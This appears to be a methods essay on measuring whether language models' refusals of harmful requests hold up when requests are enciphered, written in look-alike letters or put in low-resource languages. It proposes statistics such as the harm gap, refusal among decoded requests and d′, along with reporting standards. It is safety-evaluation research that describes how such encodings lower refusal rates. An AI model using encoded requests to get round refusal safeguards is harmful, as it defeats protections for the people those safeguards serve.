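In the formulas below, H is the refusal rate on harmful requests, B the refusal rate on harmless ones, and U the accuracy on the exam. The subscript p stands for plain text, t for all transformed requests, and d for the transformed requests that the model decoded.

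| Statistic | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in harmful refusal | H_p − H_t | 95 − 60 = 35 points |
| Harm gap lost | (H_p − B_p) − (H_t − B_t) | 85 − 18 = 67 points |
| Share of harm gap retained | (H_t − B_t) ÷ (H_p − B_p) | 18 ÷ 85 = 21% |
| Share of accuracy retained | U_t ÷ U_p | 54 ÷ 90 = 60% |
| Refusal among decoded harmful requests | H_d | 24 ÷ 60 = 40% |
| Harm gap lost among decoded requests | (H_p − B_p) − (H_d − B_d) | 85 − 30 = 55 points |

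### What each number answers

The fall in harmful refusal measures how many more harmful requests get a response other than a refusal, not how many get help. It also depends heavily on what the model does with requests it can't read. In the example, the model couldn't read 36 of the 60 harmful requests it refused in the cipher. If it had answered those 36 with gibberish, it would have refused only 24 harmful requests, and the fall would have been 71 points instead of 35.

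The judge's instructions can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues' judge counted a response that only echoed the request as a refusal, while Aziz and colleagues' judge counted garbled responses as non-refusals. Scoring the same responses with two such judges could give falls of 35 and 71 points.

The harm gap is less sensitive to this problem. If the model had answered all the undecoded requests with gibberish, it would have refused 24 harmful and 6 harmless requests, and the gap would still be 18 points. This holds only if the model treats undecoded harmful and harmless requests the same way, which is likely when it can't tell them apart.

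The loss of 67 points shows how much less the model's refusals depend on harm, whatever the reason. Some of this loss is due to poor comprehension, since a model that can't read a request has no way of judging it. If the model had kept its full 85-point gap on the 60% of requests it decoded, and had no gap on the rest, its overall gap would have been 0.60 × 85 = 51 points. The loss therefore has two parts:

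loss from not decoding = 85 − 51 = 34 points

loss among decoded requests = 51 − 18 = 33 points

The 33-point figure estimates the capability-safety gap across all requests. The 55-point figure measures the same loss among only the requests the model decoded, which were 60% of the total, and 60% of 55 is 33. The 55-point figure is the most direct test of mismatched generalization because it shows whether refusal still depends on harm when the model can read the request.

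The 40% refusal rate among decoded harmful requests can't show this by itself, because a model might refuse 40% of everything it decodes. This model refused 10% of the decoded harmless requests, the same share as in plain text, so the entire 55-point loss came from refusing fewer harmful requests.

Comparing the two retained shares shows whether refusal fell more than general ability. Here the model kept 60% of its accuracy but only 21% of its harm gap. The comparison is useful when nobody has tested decoding, but it assumes that the exam is a good measure of whether the model can read the requests. That assumption failed in one of Li and colleagues' noise tests.

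With 100 requests per arm, these figures are not very precise. Treating the two forms as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 52 to 82 points for the 67-point loss and 39 to 71 points for the 55-point loss. A paired analysis would usually narrow these intervals.

### Which requests are left

The calculation for decoded requests compares 60 enciphered requests with 100 in plain text. The 60 may be shorter or simpler than the others, and the model may treat them differently even in plain text.

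In the example, the model failed to refuse five harmful plain-text requests and wrongly refused ten harmless ones. If all 15 were among the requests it later decoded, its plain-text harm gap on the decoded requests was 92% − 17% = 75 points, and the loss was 45 points. If none were, the gap was 100 points and the loss was 70. The researchers can remove this uncertainty by calculating the plain-text gap from only the requests the model later decoded.

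That correction doesn't make the 60 requests typical of the 100, so the result still doesn't show how the model would treat the other 40 if it could read them. Selection can also differ between the two arms. In the set Zhang and colleagues used, harmful requests averaged 86.0 characters and harmless ones 73.8, so if a model struggles with longer text, more of the harmful requests might be dropped. But when they adjusted for length, the harm gap moved by at most 0.024.

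A model may also read a harmful request but refuse to write it out, so that the request is wrongly counted as undecoded. Suppose this happened with 20 of the 40 harmful requests counted as undecoded, and that the model refused them all. It would then have refused 44 of the 80 harmful requests it could read, or 55%, rather than 40%. Maskey and colleagues' results for Claude make this a realistic concern. One solution is to classify each pair by whether the model decoded the harmless request, which it has no reason to refuse. This works only if the two requests in a pair are about equally hard to read.

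Quality checks on the prompts can also change which requests remain. Zhou and colleagues kept a request only if all nine of its versions passed their checks. This preserved the pairing but left only 3 of the 20 chemical and biological requests, compared with 39 of the 48 about cybercrime. Most of the chemical and biological requests dropped out because the model that checked their meaning often returned no verdict. The final results therefore provide little evidence about one of the most dangerous kinds of request.

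Selecting cases by the model's response is even riskier. Dahir left out unclear answers when calculating refusal rates in Somali, and got about 86% for both Gemma, which has some ability in the language, and Qwen, which has almost none. Llama refused in 7 of 19 clear answers (37%) and Aya in 5 of 9 (56%), but these are too few answers for either rate to be precise.

The counts also include requests that Gemma seems to have understood but not refused. It gave ten compliant answers in Somali, and Dahir found that nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali.

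### Points, ratios and ceilings

A loss in percentage points and a retained share can support different conclusions. The table applies both calculations to Zhang and colleagues' results for look-alike letters.

| Model | Plain gap | Encoded gap | Gap lost | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, after imitation | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 36% |
| Tülu 3, after preference pairs | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 37% |
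| Tülu 3, after checked rewards | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 76% |

The first and last stages of Tülu 3's training look equally good when the gap is measured in points, and the middle stage looks worse. If the gap is measured as a share instead, the first two stages look the same and the last looks much better. Zhang and colleagues used points and concluded that training never closed the distance between the encoded gap and the plain one. Someone who used shares could reasonably say that the last stage reduced the problem.

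Qwen's gap fell by about twice as many points as Mistral's, but both models retained the same share of their plain-text gap. Mistral retained a larger share than the final Tülu 3, but Tülu 3's refusals separated harmful from harmless requests better in the encoding, with a gap of 0.46 compared with Mistral's 0.28. Mistral started with a smaller gap because it refused so few harmful requests in plain text. For anyone choosing a model for users who write in an unusual form, the gap in that form matters more than the share retained from plain text.

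Retained shares are also unstable when the plain-text gap is small, because they are calculated by dividing by that gap. A rough calculation from the published rates gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 110% for Mistral's retained share. If a model refused harmful and harmless plain-text requests at almost the same rate, its retained share would be nearly meaningless.

A rate already close to its limit can hide a change, as Mistral's high rate of harmful help in plain text may have done in Li and colleagues' experiment. Refusal rates close to 100% can do the same, and they can also make the uncertainty look too small. Gemma and Llama refused all 100 English requests in the Somali test, so every resample of those results also gave exactly 100%. Dahir therefore used the Wilson interval, which runs from 96% to 100%.

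The measure d′, from signal detection theory, spreads out rates near 0 and 1, but it has a ceiling of its own. Gupta and Tanwisuth adjust each rate before calculating it, because a rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make d′ infinite:

adjusted rate = (number refused + 0.5) ÷ (number of requests + 1)

With 100 requests per arm, a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones gets a d′ of about 5.2. With 30 per arm, the same behaviour gives about 4.3. A model can therefore score lower just because researchers tested it on fewer requests.

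### Accuracy and refusal have no common scale

Li and colleagues compare only how much each measure changes, and even that comparison depends on the choice of test. So if a model keeps 60% of its accuracy and 21% of its harm gap, this doesn't show that its safety declined three times as much as its ability.

Guessing alone can change the result. The harm gap is 0 when refusal has nothing to do with harm, but accuracy on a four-option exam is 25% when the model knows nothing. If the invented exam had four options per question, the share of accuracy retained above guessing would be

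(54 − 25) ÷ (90 − 25) = 45%

rather than 60%. Accuracy could also fall faster on an exam with harder questions, even though the model could read the cipher equally well. An experimenter could thus make refusal look better or worse relative to ability just by choosing another exam.

The harm gap also mixes how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones with how readily it refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth use d′ for the first and a criterion for the second:

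c = −½ × [z(H) + z(B)]

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the criterion, c, as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two kinds of case. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's version, a positive c means the model is reluctant to refuse. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* counts taking an action as the positive response, so a positive c there indicates caution instead.

The invented model has a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of −0.2 in plain text. For the requests it decoded, d′ is about 1.0 and c is 0.7. On these decoded requests, its refusals distinguish the two arms less well, and it is also more reluctant to refuse. More examples of refusal might correct its reluctance, but they could also increase over-refusal unless the model gets better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

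Researchers could measure a second distinction on the same requests instead of comparing an exam score with a refusal rate. For example, they could ask the model whether each request concerns money, then subtract the percentage of "yes" answers on requests about other subjects from the percentage on requests about money. This topic gap would run from 0 to 100 points for a model that does better than chance, like the harm gap. If the topic gap fell from 90 to 80 points in a cipher while the harm gap fell from 85 to 18, general confusion would be a poor explanation for the drop in the harm gap. The two distinctions might still differ in difficulty, so researchers should choose a topic question that is about as hard as judging harm in plain text.

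Combining comprehension and refusal in one safety score would hide these differences. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) examined answers in nine languages about coercive control of women. One system almost always refused but recognized almost nothing about the situation, and another did the reverse. An average could give both systems a middling score, although they would need opposite improvements.

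### Decoding on request and understanding in use

In a decoding test, the model has to recover the words of a request, while in the refusal test it has to respond to them. A model might be able to decode a text when told to but not do so before answering. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 8B gave much less harmful help when it always restated coded requests in plain English first. A separate decoding score would not have shown this difference.

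Jiang and colleagues therefore looked for signs of comprehension in the response itself. Their operative understanding rate is the share of responses that both identify the harmful request and treat it as the task to answer. Informed refusals and safe alternatives both count. Translating the request or commenting on its grammar doesn't count, because the model has recovered the words without treating them as a request.

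The measure distinguishes between cases with the same rate of harmful answers. GPT-4o gave harmful help with 2.9% of the requests in both Toki Pona and the Caesar cipher, but it understood only 15.2% of them in Toki Pona, compared with 96.2% in the cipher. The low rate of harmful help is therefore evidence of safe behaviour only in the cipher. When the researchers rewrote the Toki Pona requests in increasingly explicit English, understanding rose by 15 to 41 points in all six models, while harmful help rose in some and fell in others.

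The rate also has weaknesses. A bare refusal reveals little about what the model understood, and Jiang and colleagues used different rules for such refusals in English than in the less common languages, which could explain some of the apparent loss of comprehension. They also didn't test harmless requests, so their figures don't measure how often the models would have refused those.

Blocked responses can distort the rate too. When requests contained words drawn with text characters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 understood every request it responded to, but its understanding rate was only 45.7% because the other 54.3% of its responses were blocked or empty. We can calculate this because Jiang and colleagues include blocked responses in the total but also report them separately.

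Testing both kinds of comprehension is safest. Decoding accuracy shows what a model can recover when asked, and its answers to harmless requests in the same form show whether it uses that ability when answering. If a model decodes 95% of harmless requests but gives relevant answers to only 40% of them, decoding accuracy overstates the comprehension available when it answers or refuses.

### The minimum a study should report

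Zhang and colleagues' six-cell design, with two arms and three conditions, is a good basis for a minimum standard. The middle condition measures the effect of any added instructions or announcement.

| Arm | Plain text | Plain text with the added instructions | Transformed text with the same instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refused, helped, unclear, blocked | Refused, helped, unclear, blocked | Refused, helped, unclear, blocked; decoded or not |
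| Matched harmless | Refused, helped, unclear, blocked | Refused, helped, unclear, blocked | Refused, helped, unclear, blocked; decoded or not |

If the transformed requests need no added instructions, as with an ordinary translation, the middle column is unnecessary, which leaves four cells. The system prompt and response length limit should be the same in every cell.

From these cells, a study should report at least the following:

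- The number of responses of each kind in every cell, so that readers can calculate other statistics.
- The share of requests decoded in each arm, and the share of harmless requests that received useful help in each form.
- The harm gap in each form and the change between them, with a confidence interval based on paired requests.
- The harm gap among decoded requests, beside the plain-text gap for those same requests.
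- The rate of harmful help in each form, judged separately from refusal.
- The judge's agreement with human labels on refusal and on harmful help, checked separately in each form.

Researchers should save the verdict on every request, as well as the totals. Zhang and colleagues kept individual verdicts only for the encoded requests, so they couldn't calculate paired intervals when they separated the effect of the template from that of the characters. Researchers also need to repeat runs to measure random variation.

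With 100 requests per arm, the six cells require 600 responses and 200 decoding tests for each model. This takes little compute for small models. Zhang and colleagues ran one model through all their conditions in 20 to 75 minutes on a single graphics processor. Checking the labels by hand would probably take longer, especially in a language that few of the researchers can read.
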